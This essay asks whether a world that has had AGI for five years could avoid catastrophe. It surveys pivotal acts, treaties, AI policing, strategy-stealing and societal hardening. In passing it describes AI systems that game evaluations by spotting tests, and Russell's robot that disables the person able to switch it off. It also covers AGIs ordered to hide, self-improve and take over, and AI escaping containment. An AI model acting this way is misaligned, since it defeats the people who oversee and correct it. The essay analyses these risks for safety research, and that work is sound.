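# Could a world with AGI for five years avoid catastrophe, and what containment would it need?

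## What the question asks, and why the number of years matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the mental work people do, at least as well as they do. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Several companies are trying to build both. Much of the argument about whether they can do so safely concerns how builders should test the first such machine and whether it will pursue the aims they intended.

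Suppose that AGI has existed for five years. Copies of it run in offices, laboratories, ministries and armies, since a program costs little to copy. Rivals have caught up with the first builder, and more groups can build AGI each year. There has been no catastrophe so far. Could such a world continue to avoid catastrophe, and what would it have to do?

### Whether AGI already exists

Some people think the five years have already begun. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Astra did score 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests an AI in unfamiliar environments without instructions, and 99.9% when the testers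 ran it through an adapter that preserves its reasoning between requests. The independent researchers in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attribute such scores to heavy prompt optimisation.

Part of the disagreement is about what "AGI" means. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general even though they were barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago. Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire Internet first.

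In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with the company's model Claude. A day later, two bodies that maintain the proof-checking language Lean certified the 17-million-line proof, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that only a week before, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Elon Musk announced that superintelligence was here. The AI researcher Yann LeCun responded that no car yet drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between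 Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

LeCun's examples are mostly physical tasks, which a definition of AGI based on mental work excludes. Ethan Mollick's evidence is more relevant. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he tried Anthropic's newest model on tasks ranging from hacking a keyboard to starting a business. His standard for AGI was lenient. It required an AI to be as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer, which excludes dealing with other people and most actual jobs. He still judged the model only "almost" AGI, because it falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. Google DeepMind's leaders also treat AGI as still to come. Its co-founder Shane Legg raised his odds of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November results, Inc. Russia reported, and its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls AGI the company's guiding ambition in Mint's *Google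 AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). If AGI means an AI that can do nearly all mental work, the world at the end of 2026 looks close to it but not there, and the five years have probably not begun.

### What five years add

A developer that wants its AGI to be safe on the day of release has one system to test and one group of staff to vet. That is already hard, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluation. Even if the developer succeeds, its success covers only one system, run by one operator, under the conditions of that day.

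Safety over five years has to cover every system and every operator. The first AGI will have successors. Customers will give its copies tools and instructions that the developer never tried, thieves may take it, and rivals who skipped the tests will build their own. Even the most careful group's precautions do not protect anyone from a less careful group. In a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that even if the first three factions with AGI hold back from running it at lethal strength, the fourth will not. The difficulty remains even if one is less certain of this than he is.

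AI systems would also change during those five years. In *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander (2026), who writes about AI forecasting, gives odds for how long various developments would take after the first AGI. He defines AGI as an AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is a slightly weaker standard than nearly all mental work.

| Time from the first AGI until... | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
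|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| The "point of no return" | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

Alexander defines the point of no return as the moment after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He admits that this row is a rough attempt to multiply some of the others, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but their order of magnitude matters. On these odds, a world five years into AGI more likely than not contains machines that outthink the best humans in most fields, and has a 25 to 50 percent chance of having passed the point of no return. It might have passed that point quietly,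 so a world could go five years without a catastrophe and still have lost the ability to prevent one.

Whether people keep their grip depends on two rates of change. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write the "capability–control gap" as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI(t) stands for what AI systems can do of consequence at time t, and C_control(t) for the combined ability of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, limit and interrupt them. If capability grows faster than control, the gap widens. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can compute G, and a widening gap need not mean disaster if the safeguards began with a wide margin. The notation does make plain why a safeguard that was adequate in the first year may fail in the fifth without anyone having weakened it.

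### The routes to catastrophe

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three outcomes that count as catastrophes: human extinction, an irreparable collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over civilisation's future. A world full of AGI could reach these outcomes in several ways.

- **A rogue AI.** An AI slips out of anyone's effective control and acts in the world on its own. The likeliest reason is misalignment: it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend, and human interference gets in the way of them.
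- **Human misuse.** A person or group turns AI to mass harm, for instance by designing a pathogen or attacking the computers that run a country's essential services. The AI may work exactly as its makers intended.
- **War between AI-armed states.** AI upsets the balance of power, or seems about to. Alexander's example is a state on the verge of losing the race to superintelligence, which strikes the leader with nuclear weapons while it still can.
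- **Gradual loss of human control.** People and institutions hand one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they have no realistic way to take them back.

The routes overlap. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists a similar set but puts more weight on a small group of people using AI to seize power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) guesses that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will most likely be a "hot mess" of many simultaneous failures, with no single one to blame. The evidence for the routes is also uneven. Bengio and colleagues' report describes some harms from AI, such as fraud, as well documented and others as uncertain. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give probabilities, and warn that proving one step on a route doesn't prove the rest. For example, an AI causing a severe accident wouldn't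 show that it could defeat every attempt at recovery.

### Two senses of containment

Containment is any measure that limits what an AI can reach or do, and people use the word for two rather different undertakings.

One form of containment is to hold a particular AI in a closed system. The operator runs it on a sealed computer or a restricted network, gives it few tools, and has a person or another AI monitor what it does. This containment fails when the AI finds a way out or somebody lets it out.

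The other kind of containment limits AI across a whole society. Governments might control who can buy the specialised chips that AGI runs on, license the groups that train it, keep the most powerful models from the general public, or make laboratories screen orders for dangerous DNA. This kind of containment fails if even one capable group stays outside the rules, whether or not any AI escapes.

Sealing one AGI inside a secure computer does not protect against people who run another one unsealed, and rules that confine AGI to a few licensed sites achieve little if the AI can escape from them. The world of the thought experiment needs both measures. The sealed computer mainly addresses the problem of the first day, while the added difficulty of five years falls mostly on the society-wide limits, which weaken over time. Barak expects that steady progress in models anyone can download will eventually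 make it impossible to block access to dangerous biological advice, and he would use such restrictions to buy time for other defences. Restricting AI also leaves it with whoever does the restricting, so a measure against rogue AI or misuse may make it easier to seize power.

### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A small yearly risk adds up over time. If the chance of catastrophe is p each year, the chance of at least one in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Over five years, a yearly chance of 2% becomes 9.6%, and 10% becomes 41%. These numbers, like all those that follow, are illustrations chosen for easy arithmetic, not estimates of the actual danger.

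A yearly rate for the whole world doesn't show AGI spreading to more groups, so it is more useful to count group-years, where one group-year is one group holding AGI for one year. Suppose 5 groups hold AGI in the first year, the number doubles each year, and each group has a 1-in-1,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose.

| Year | Groups with AGI | Group-years so far | Chance of catastrophe in that year | Chance so far |
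|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 10 | 15 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 20 | 35 | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| 4 | 40 | 75 | 3.9% | 7.2% |
| 5 | 80 | 155 | 7.7% | 14.4% |

In this example, the total risk reaches about 14% over five years, even though no group is reckless and no group's yearly risk grows. Half of that total comes from the fifth year. A sixth year with 160 groups would raise the total to 27%. To hold the five-year figure to 1%, each group would have to keep its risk to roughly 1 in 15,000 a year. Halving the number of groups would reduce the total about as much as halving each group's risk, which is the arithmetical case for stopping the spread.

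The calculation depends on assumptions that may well be false. The most important is that each group's risk of failure is independent of the others'. In practice, groups may copy the same methods and so share the same flaw. In the extreme case, all the groups in a given year fail together or not at all. Each group's risk is still 1 in 1,000 a year, but the chance of any failure in five years drops from 14% to 0.5%. However, a failure in the fifth year would hit all eighty groups at once and leave none of them able to respond.

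The yearly risk may also change over time. Suppose the risk for the whole world starts at 10% and halves every year as people learn. The total risk is then 18% after five years and never passes 19%. A steady yearly risk of 2% starts lower, but the total passes 60% within fifty years. Over long periods, the direction of the risk matters more than its starting point. The danger may also not be spread across years. Alexander ties much of his risk estimate to one moment, the crossing of the point of no return. At the present level of effort on safety, he puts the odds at one in five that whichever AIs get there first will be bent on wiping people out. If he is right, years without a catastrophe before the crossing are little evidence that it will be safe.

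Five years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence that the yearly risk is low, even if that risk is constant. A world with a 2% yearly risk avoids catastrophe for five years about 90% of the time, and a world with a 10% risk does so about 59% of the time. Five such years therefore favour the 2% figure over the 10% figure by only about three to two.

Finally, the group-year sum counts a failure by any one group as a catastrophe for everyone. If the other seventy-nine groups could use their own AGI to catch and stop the eightieth, most failures would be survivable and the 14% estimate would be far too high. If a single escaped or misused AGI is enough to cause a catastrophe, the calculation holds, and only the failure rate and the number of groups remain in dispute.

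## The view that such a world ends unless the next AGI is prevented

Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that a single failure is enough to end the world, and that the only remedy is therefore to keep more groups from getting AGI. He gave his reasons in a group chat in September 2021. Other writers have since reached much the same conclusion from different premises.

### The argument of 2021

Yudkowsky describes an AGI that becomes more capable as its operators add computing power. He thinks that for a long time nobody will know how to run it at full strength without killing everyone. A careful developer can survive by running it below full strength. The danger comes from the people who get AGI next, and his argument from there to the end of the world has four steps.

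1. **Followers arrive soon.** He expected the next group to have AGI within three months to two years. In his example DeepMind comes first and another company follows a year later. If that company is Anthropic, it may also hold back. Then the technology starts to reach Facebook's researchers, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies that steal copies from one another.
2. **Secrets leak.** Suppose 150 people at a company know the method and every system administrator can copy the model. Somebody will talk over a beer, and somebody else will take a copy once things start to go visibly wrong. Closing the doors when AGI is plainly near comes too late, because by then researchers have published almost everything a rival needs.
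3. **The least careful holder decides the outcome.** China and Russia might steal the code and sensibly leave it alone, while France steals it and passes it to three French companies. Nobody in this story wants to end the world. Many developers, Yudkowsky said, would run a misaligned AGI because they found it exciting or profitable and did not expect it to kill anyone.
4. **A safe AI is too weak to stop them.** One participant suggested using AI only for narrow tasks, where people understand why each action is good before they approve it. Yudkowsky agreed that this could be safe, but said that no such AI could prevent the next group from building a dangerous one. An AI that could do so would have to work on things like molecular machinery, where he thinks people cannot check its output.

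The careful developer therefore has to make a very powerful AGI trustworthy before the followers arrive, without being able to check the AGI's work. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could do this, so he called the difficulty technical rather than social. In his view, even a few major governments acting together could not hold the followers off unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it.

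The early steps of the argument are better supported than the later ones. Much depends on the assumption that more computing power will take an AGI all the way to lethal ability. When a participant objected that GPT, OpenAI's line of language models, would not kill everyone however much its makers scaled it up, Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 did not scale and that he expected AGI to look more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself to play games. The systems now closest to AGI grew out of language models, so he seems to have been wrong about the design. This offers little reassurance, because language models did not stall as he expected. He also allowed that AGI might stay for a while above human level but short of superintelligence, and a world that lasts five years with AGI needs something like that pause.

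### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky's solution is a **pivotal act**, meaning a single action, usually done with the first AGI, that stops everyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example is to "burn all GPUs", the chips on which developers train and run AI. Useful actions such as publishing good safety research or persuading two of the leading companies to slow down do not qualify, because some other group could still go ahead a few months later.

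The act has to be forceful, and it has to come early, while one group or a handful hold AGI. In *AGI Ruin*, his later essay on this argument, Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had managed to name a "pivotal weak act", meaning something an AI could do that is weak enough to be safe but still prevents every other AGI from being built. He thinks none exists, because if a mild measure would work, people could carry it out today without AGI.

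### From the pivotal act to a worldwide ban

In 2021 Yudkowsky had little faith in politics. Asked whether public fear might slow the research, he guessed it would add three months or perhaps two years, and wondered what anyone would do with the time. His institute, MIRI, now looks to governments. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls for an effective worldwide ban on developing superintelligence until people know how to build it safely. As a first step it proposes an "off switch", meaning that governments would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and agree in advance who can order a shutdown and how. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea into a draft treaty.

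MIRI's case is also simpler than the argument of 2021 because it no longer depends on a fourth, careless group. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the treaty opens with the claim that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. Developers grow these systems by training and cannot see or set their goals, MIRI argues, so a superintelligence will probably have goals its makers never intended, and people will be in its way. The argument is the same whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds it. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond forcefully and soon.

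That number is a judgement based mainly on how hard MIRI thinks it is to give an AI the right goals. It also applies to superintelligence, whereas the world in this thought experiment starts with AGI. On MIRI's view, such a world could reach its fifth year only if its AIs had stayed short of superintelligence or somebody had worked out how to give them the right goals. Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will clearly outthink the top human geniuses within four years of AGI, which suggests that AIs still short of superintelligence in the fifth year would be close to it.

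### How quickly AGI would spread

AGI can also reach new groups without a leak, because training methods improve. The computation needed for a given ability falls each year, so a group that could not afford AGI in the first year may afford it in the fifth. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year and the price of computation stays fixed, a training run that cost C at the start costs C/rⁿ after n years. The table applies this formula to a $1 billion run, using assumed values of r.

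| Years after the first AGI | Falls 2-fold a year | Falls 3-fold a year | Falls 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 1 | $500 million | $333 million | $167 million |
| 2 | $250 million | $111 million | $28 million |
| 3 | $125 million | $37 million | $4.6 million |
| 4 | $63 million | $12 million | $772,000 |
| 5 | $31 million | $4.1 million | $129,000 |

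If the requirement falls 3-fold a year, it will be 243 times smaller after five years, and a medium-sized company could pay for the run. At 6-fold a year, it will be 7,776 times smaller, and the run will cost less than many houses. If cheaper chips also halved the price of computation every two and a half years, the last two figures in the bottom row would drop to about $1 million and $32,000.

The true rate is hard to determine. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴, about an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models score almost the same on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. GPT-5 scores 150 and Kimi 148, with wide and overlapping margins of error. Taken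 at face value, these figures mean that the computation needed to reach this level fell 11-fold in under six months, far faster than any rate in the table. But Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 "speculative", and Moonshot may already have been training models more efficiently than OpenAI. A company can also save computation by training its model on the output of a stronger one, but only while a stronger one exists.

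The table leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a newcomer would pay more than it shows. It also leaves out the cost of running the AGI. Someone who trains one for $129,000 can probably afford to run relatively few copies, while the leaders run millions.

Open-weight models remove even the cost of training, because their developers publish the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and change them. Epoch found that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average. Its earlier figure was three months, so the gap has not been closing on this measure. The gap is somewhat wider for hacking and related skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months as of October 2026, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security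 Institute found four to seven. Hardware is a weaker barrier than one might expect, since models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the frontier within a year, as Epoch reported in August 2025.

Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years for the followers therefore looks about right, or even too long, since after four months the followers include everyone with a suitable computer. The four-month lag may not carry over to AGI, for two reasons. Companies may keep their strongest systems in-house, where no public index measures them. Developers also choose whether to publish their models, and they or governments could stop publication once a model was plainly dangerous, so the lag shows only how fast AGI would spread if nobody intervened.

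### Disaster with obedient AIs

Yudkowsky assumes that AGI will be misaligned. Seth Herd, who works on alignment, drops that assumption in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) and still foresees disaster. He expects developers to build AGIs that do what their owners tell them. He thinks this is easier than building AGIs with good values of their own, and that it suits the people in charge because they like power.

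He also expects AI to improve fairly slowly at first. The first AGI could then attempt a pivotal act only by ordinary means, such as sabotaging rival projects through their software and watching for new ones. That might fail or provoke a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try. So AGI spreads, and the copies soon become capable of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own ability to improve itself. At some point an owner tells his AGI to hide, build automated factories, improve itself and take over. Others cannot easily prepare for an attack they don't foresee, so Herd thinks whoever strikes first probably wins.

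The most ruthless owners are the readiest to give that order. Decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction, and while they hesitate somebody worse may act. Herd describes this as a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with more players joining all the time. In such a game, each player does better by attacking, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if nobody attacked.

That description is too strong for owners who would rather share a peaceful world than rule one. Suppose an owner values peace at P, victory at W and defeat at nothing. Let p be the chance that a first strike succeeds, and s the chance that somebody else strikes if this owner waits. Striking then pays if

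pW > (1 − s)P.

An owner who values ruling the world twice as much as peace will strike at anything better than even odds, even if they expect no one else to strike. A peaceable owner, who values victory no more than peace, will strike only if their chance of winning is greater than the chance that no one else strikes. If each of the other owners has a 1% chance of striking, the peaceable one must be more than 92% sure of winning when there are nine owners in all. With eighty owners, about 45% is enough. The spread of AGI makes it more likely that someone ruthless has one, and gives everyone else a reason to strike first.

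These percentages are invented, and the result depends heavily on p. If first strikes usually fail, even ruthless owners have reason to wait. Herd describes a scenario in which the attacker hides and outgrows everyone else, but he does not show that defenders with their own AGIs would fail to notice the attacker's factories.

A commenter under the post found a tension between Herd's claims that a pivotal act would be very hard and that the first attacker would probably win. To win for good, an attacker must be able to stop anyone else from building a rival AI, which is itself a pivotal act. Herd accepted that the same abilities serve both an attacker and someone trying to prevent rival AIs. He replied that a successful pivotal act may still be bloody, so decent owners will delay it until it is even bloodier, and the worst owner may be the one who finally performs it.

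The answer works, but it changes the argument, because scruples and timing are now what keep the good owners from acting. An attack that the first AGI cannot carry out may be feasible for its successors. Herd moved in this direction in a later edit, writing that the first groups with AGI will probably attempt a pivotal act before the technology spreads, even at some risk. He hopes the act will be a global moratorium, which they would enforce with their AGIs while sharing the benefits widely. He thinks the world might survive a handful of AGIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely, and notes that the nuclear stand-off has so far had only nine participants.

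### When it would be necessary to act first

Eli Tyre asks what has to be true of conflict between AIs for any of this to follow. Tyre's *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* arrives at a compound condition. A pre-emptive act is needed if there is some form of attack that

- favours the attacker over the defender, or favours the more intelligent side over the side with more resources; and
- is cheap to develop and use, or possible to develop and use quietly.

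Nuclear weapons meet only the first half. There is little defence against them, but they need scarce uranium and a large, conspicuous industry, so states have limited them to about nine countries. Tyre writes that if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass, the world would have very little hope of controlling nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky usually describes an attack that would meet both halves, in which an AI orders proteins by post and uses them to build microscopic machines.

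The division between intelligence and resources matters because a new AGI starts with few resources. Tyre imagines two AIs that each command a fleet of drones and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one needs to match the other. If a few are enough, humanity and its many ordinary AIs can outmatch a single new AGI that is far more intelligent. If no realistic number is enough, they have to prevent anyone from switching the new AGI on.

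Tyre thinks the condition probably holds, because the attacker will choose an area where defence lacks the upper hand. Even if defence is ahead everywhere when the first AGIs appear, each new generation of AI will make possible technologies for which the balance between attack and defence is unknown. There would be many such generations over five years, and the condition has to come true in only one of them.

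One of Tyre's readers objected that an advantage in attack has rarely won wars. Russia could choose among many ways to attack Ukraine and still did not overrun it. German submarines had a great advantage over Allied shipping in the First World War and were winning in the Atlantic for a time, but Germany lost the war. Tyre did not claim to have an answer, but he suggested that attackers usually want to seize things rather than destroy everyone, which rules out their most effective weapons, and that people remember the evenly matched wars because the lopsided ones ended quickly or never began. The objection weakens the step from "attack has the advantage somewhere" to "the attacker wins", because an attack would have to be decisive as well as easy to launch.

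### Whether it has to be a single act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees that humanity needs to change course but objects to asking one group to bring that about. Critch's *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argues that an institution does harm merely by planning to shut down everyone else. Critch (2022) explains in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that other laboratories would fear the institution was about to destroy the world by mistake, and would race to carry out their own plan first. The institution would also have to recruit people willing to break into other companies and ignore national borders, and its chief executive could not be sure that they would never turn on him.

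Critch proposes a **pivotal process**, in which many institutions each bring about part of the change. His example is an "immune system" against rogue AI, consisting of a far more secure internet and a network of devices that can disable computers with an electromagnetic pulse. This would be a pivotal act if one company built and imposed all of it, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed, built and installed the parts in their own territories. The process would also change the world piece by piece, leaving time to notice mistakes. Critch considers attempting it safer and more practical than attempting a pivotal act, but does not predict that humanity will succeed.

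Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would run the pulse devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that he had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and he thought Critch's version sounded gentler mainly because it was vague. His objection to the example is fair, because any measure that stops everybody has to deal with those who refuse, however many institutions take part. But Critch's distinction still holds, since states that have agreed on rules and enforce them openly give one another less reason to panic than a company with a secret plan does. MIRI's draft treaty would be a pivotal process if many governments carried it out, so the two sides are closer on this point than they were in 2022.

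Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argues that well-aligned AIs could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions. They could speed up alignment research, produce convincing demonstrations of the risk, and take up what he calls the "free energy", the unused opportunities that a rogue AI would otherwise exploit to grow, such as profitable work nobody is doing. He adds that a laboratory powerful enough to take away the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and that governments would see this and respond accordingly. He therefore thinks ordinary political influence is a more likely route even to strict limits on AI.

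Christiano accepts that AI systems could well disempower humanity permanently, perhaps in an abrupt coup, and that people would have very little chance against an extremely powerful misaligned AI. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about how the world would reach that point. Yudkowsky's stories have one AI that can build decisive weapons in a world otherwise much like today's. Christiano expects slightly weaker AIs to come first and, by the time such an AI exists, to have either transformed research and defence or caused a disaster in a more mundane way. He acknowledges stating most of these disagreements without argument.

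Because training costs fall, a newcomer in the fifth year can spend $4.1 million to train an AGI about as capable as the leader's was in the first. If Christiano is right, that newcomer faces defenders with five more years of progress behind them, and is dangerous only if they have neglected their defences. If Yudkowsky is right, once an AI can find a way to kill everyone, it hardly matters how much better the other AIs are. His conclusion therefore requires that some attack be within reach of a cheap, outdated AGI and still be impossible for much better AIs to block.

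## The view that many AIs and a hardened society can hold

Other researchers think a world full of AGI can survive such an attack because most of its AIs will work for people who want the world to last, and because those people can make their bodies, computers and institutions much harder to attack. They expect friendly AIs to catch most attackers early, and a hardened society to survive the attacks the AIs miss.

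### Police for AIs

The idea of AI policing, in which AIs watch, catch and stop other AIs, is older than the systems now close to AGI. In 2019 Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published an article claiming that people greatly overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover, because intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Several researchers argued with them online, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange.

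Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered with a toy model. A robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby will switch it off with a small probability p, and the robot has a button that disables the person. Pressing the button raises the chance of coffee from 1 − p to 1, so the best plan includes pressing it, although nobody programmed the robot to seek power or survival.

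LeCun replied that this would matter only if people were clever enough to build such a machine and foolish enough to leave out the safeguards, like a carmaker who forgets the brakes. If the safeguards failed anyway, he said, a second machine designed solely to neutralise the first would always win, given similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones. Zador imagined "protector robots", at least as well armed as the coffee robots, that would make killing people too risky to be a good plan. Russell called the proposal terrifying. Yoshua Bengio, who was moderating, thought Russell was worried that the protectors would carry weapons and might be misaligned themselves. LeCun answered that they would resemble police rather than soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AIs.

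The claim about specialised machines is the weakest part of this argument. It holds for chess, where an opponent can only play chess. A rogue AI can choose among hacking, bribery, biology and persuasion, and an AI would have to understand all of these to recognise them. The policing AIs would therefore be general too, and their makers would have the same difficulty giving them the right aims. LeCun suggested that equally powerful AIs could help by judging the others' behaviour, much as one neural network judges another's output in a common method of training image generators. Bengio pointed out that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a judge that never changes ends up producing one narrow kind of output.

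LeCun's condition about computing power is more promising. Human police prevail mostly because they outnumber any one gang. If defenders run a hundred times as many AIs as an attacker, the defenders' AIs can be somewhat less clever and still prevail, unless they take the attacker's side.

### Copying the attacker's strategy

In 2019, Paul Christiano made the idea of a balance more exact with what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. The name comes from a game theory argument about games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player in such a game had a winning strategy, the first could make any move and then use that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

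In his version, Christiano assumes that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use an analogous one to gain about as much. Their influence has to be "flexible", meaning useful for whatever they later decide they want, as money and computing power are.

Suppose misaligned AIs control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, split among 99 groups that are each as rich as the AIs. If every group can do whatever the AIs do, the AIs and the groups are all in the same position, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the influence. People would therefore keep 99% on average, and they could do better by joining forces to shut the AIs down.

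The symmetry has to be close if it is to last. Suppose people double their resources every year, while the AIs have some advantage that nobody can copy and triple theirs. After n years the AIs' share is

1.5ⁿ / (99 + 1.5ⁿ).

The AIs' share of resources reaches 7% after five years and passes half in the twelfth year. If the AIs quadruple their resources every year, they hold 24% after five years and more than half in the seventh year. The growth rates are invented, but they show how a growth advantage that looks harmless in the first year can decide the outcome.

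Christiano listed eleven ways in which the assumption could fail:

1. People cannot build AIs they can trust, so they have nothing with which to copy a hostile AI's strategy.
2. Later generations come to want different things.
3. Companies, bureaucracies and other institutions pursue aims of their own.
4. People are fragile. An AI can threaten them with a plague or wreck the ecosystems they live on, and it may have no such weakness itself.
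5. A trustworthy AI does what its owner wants, so an enemy can redirect it by changing the owner's mind.
6. Some values are easier to talk people into than others.
7. A small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half of it. The majority cannot usefully make the same threat.
8. Some actors do not care whether the world survives, and can take profitable risks that others avoid.
9. AIs with simple, explicit aims strike compromises with one another more easily than people do.
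10. Part of our influence may run through simulated civilisations, where it is hard to guess which strategies work.
11. People spend their resources on many things besides the long-run future, and an AI may spend on nothing else.

Christiano considered the first the most important. He worried much less about the second, and he thought recklessness was probably not a big problem, because causing extinction deliberately looks much easier than causing it by accident. But he was writing about the very long run, and the order of importance changes over five years, because values drift over generations, while a plague, a threat or a campaign of persuasion can do its damage in weeks. He thought people could survive even those by isolating themselves or, in the extreme, storing their bodies for later revival, but most of them would hate a world that required it.

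The argument also assumes that people start with most of the resources and with AIs they can trust. If developers have failed at alignment and sold their AIs everywhere, the misaligned AIs are the majority, and by the same reasoning their majority protects them.

### Hardening bodies, networks and information

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has a programme for making people less fragile called "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It would speed up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers, and favour those that do not give more power to a central authority. *d/acc* (2025) covers physical defence, disease, computer security and the defence of information. He argues that free and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland, and that where defence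 is hard, people end up ruled by the strongest. He wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

His example is a pandemic in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus within days, and pocket air testers get an update to detect it. Filters and ventilation already remove much of it from indoor air. When 60% of people wear a mask after their tester warns them and stay at home if they are infected, the disease dies out in two months. Simulations suggest it would have been five times worse than Covid had it struck twenty years earlier.

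The objection Buterin found most compelling is that all this takes decades, and the world may have three years until AGI and another three until superintelligence. In case AI develops that fast, he proposed two measures that go beyond defence. He would first extend legal liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks, to give hospitals, laboratories and computer operators a reason to secure what they own. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week, and nobody could authorise one chip without authorising them all.

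In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that all other safeguards depend on computer security. They expect knowledge of how to build AGI to spread quickly and some people to release AGIs into the world. Other systems can hold those AGIs to agreed rules only if the computers that enforce the rules are secure. According to the paper, most of the necessary techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, which lets a program use only the files and devices it has permission for, so that a hijacked program can do little damage.

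Hardly anyone uses these techniques, because a software industry worth trillions of dollars is built on insecure systems. Peterson and colleagues hope that secure systems can grow up alongside the old ones and gradually replace them, as personal computers replaced mainframes. They do not expect a disaster to speed this up. They predict that after a major breach, frightened organisations will spend more on the familiar methods that failed, because people are least willing to experiment in an emergency.

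Their long-term proposal is an "active shield", a network of automated defences that detect attacks with advanced nanotechnology and watch one another for faults. They would publish the design and have many countries switch it on at the same time. Once running, the shield would hold an effective monopoly of force, so it is less decentralised than it sounds. Anyone who could corrupt the network would gain that monopoly.

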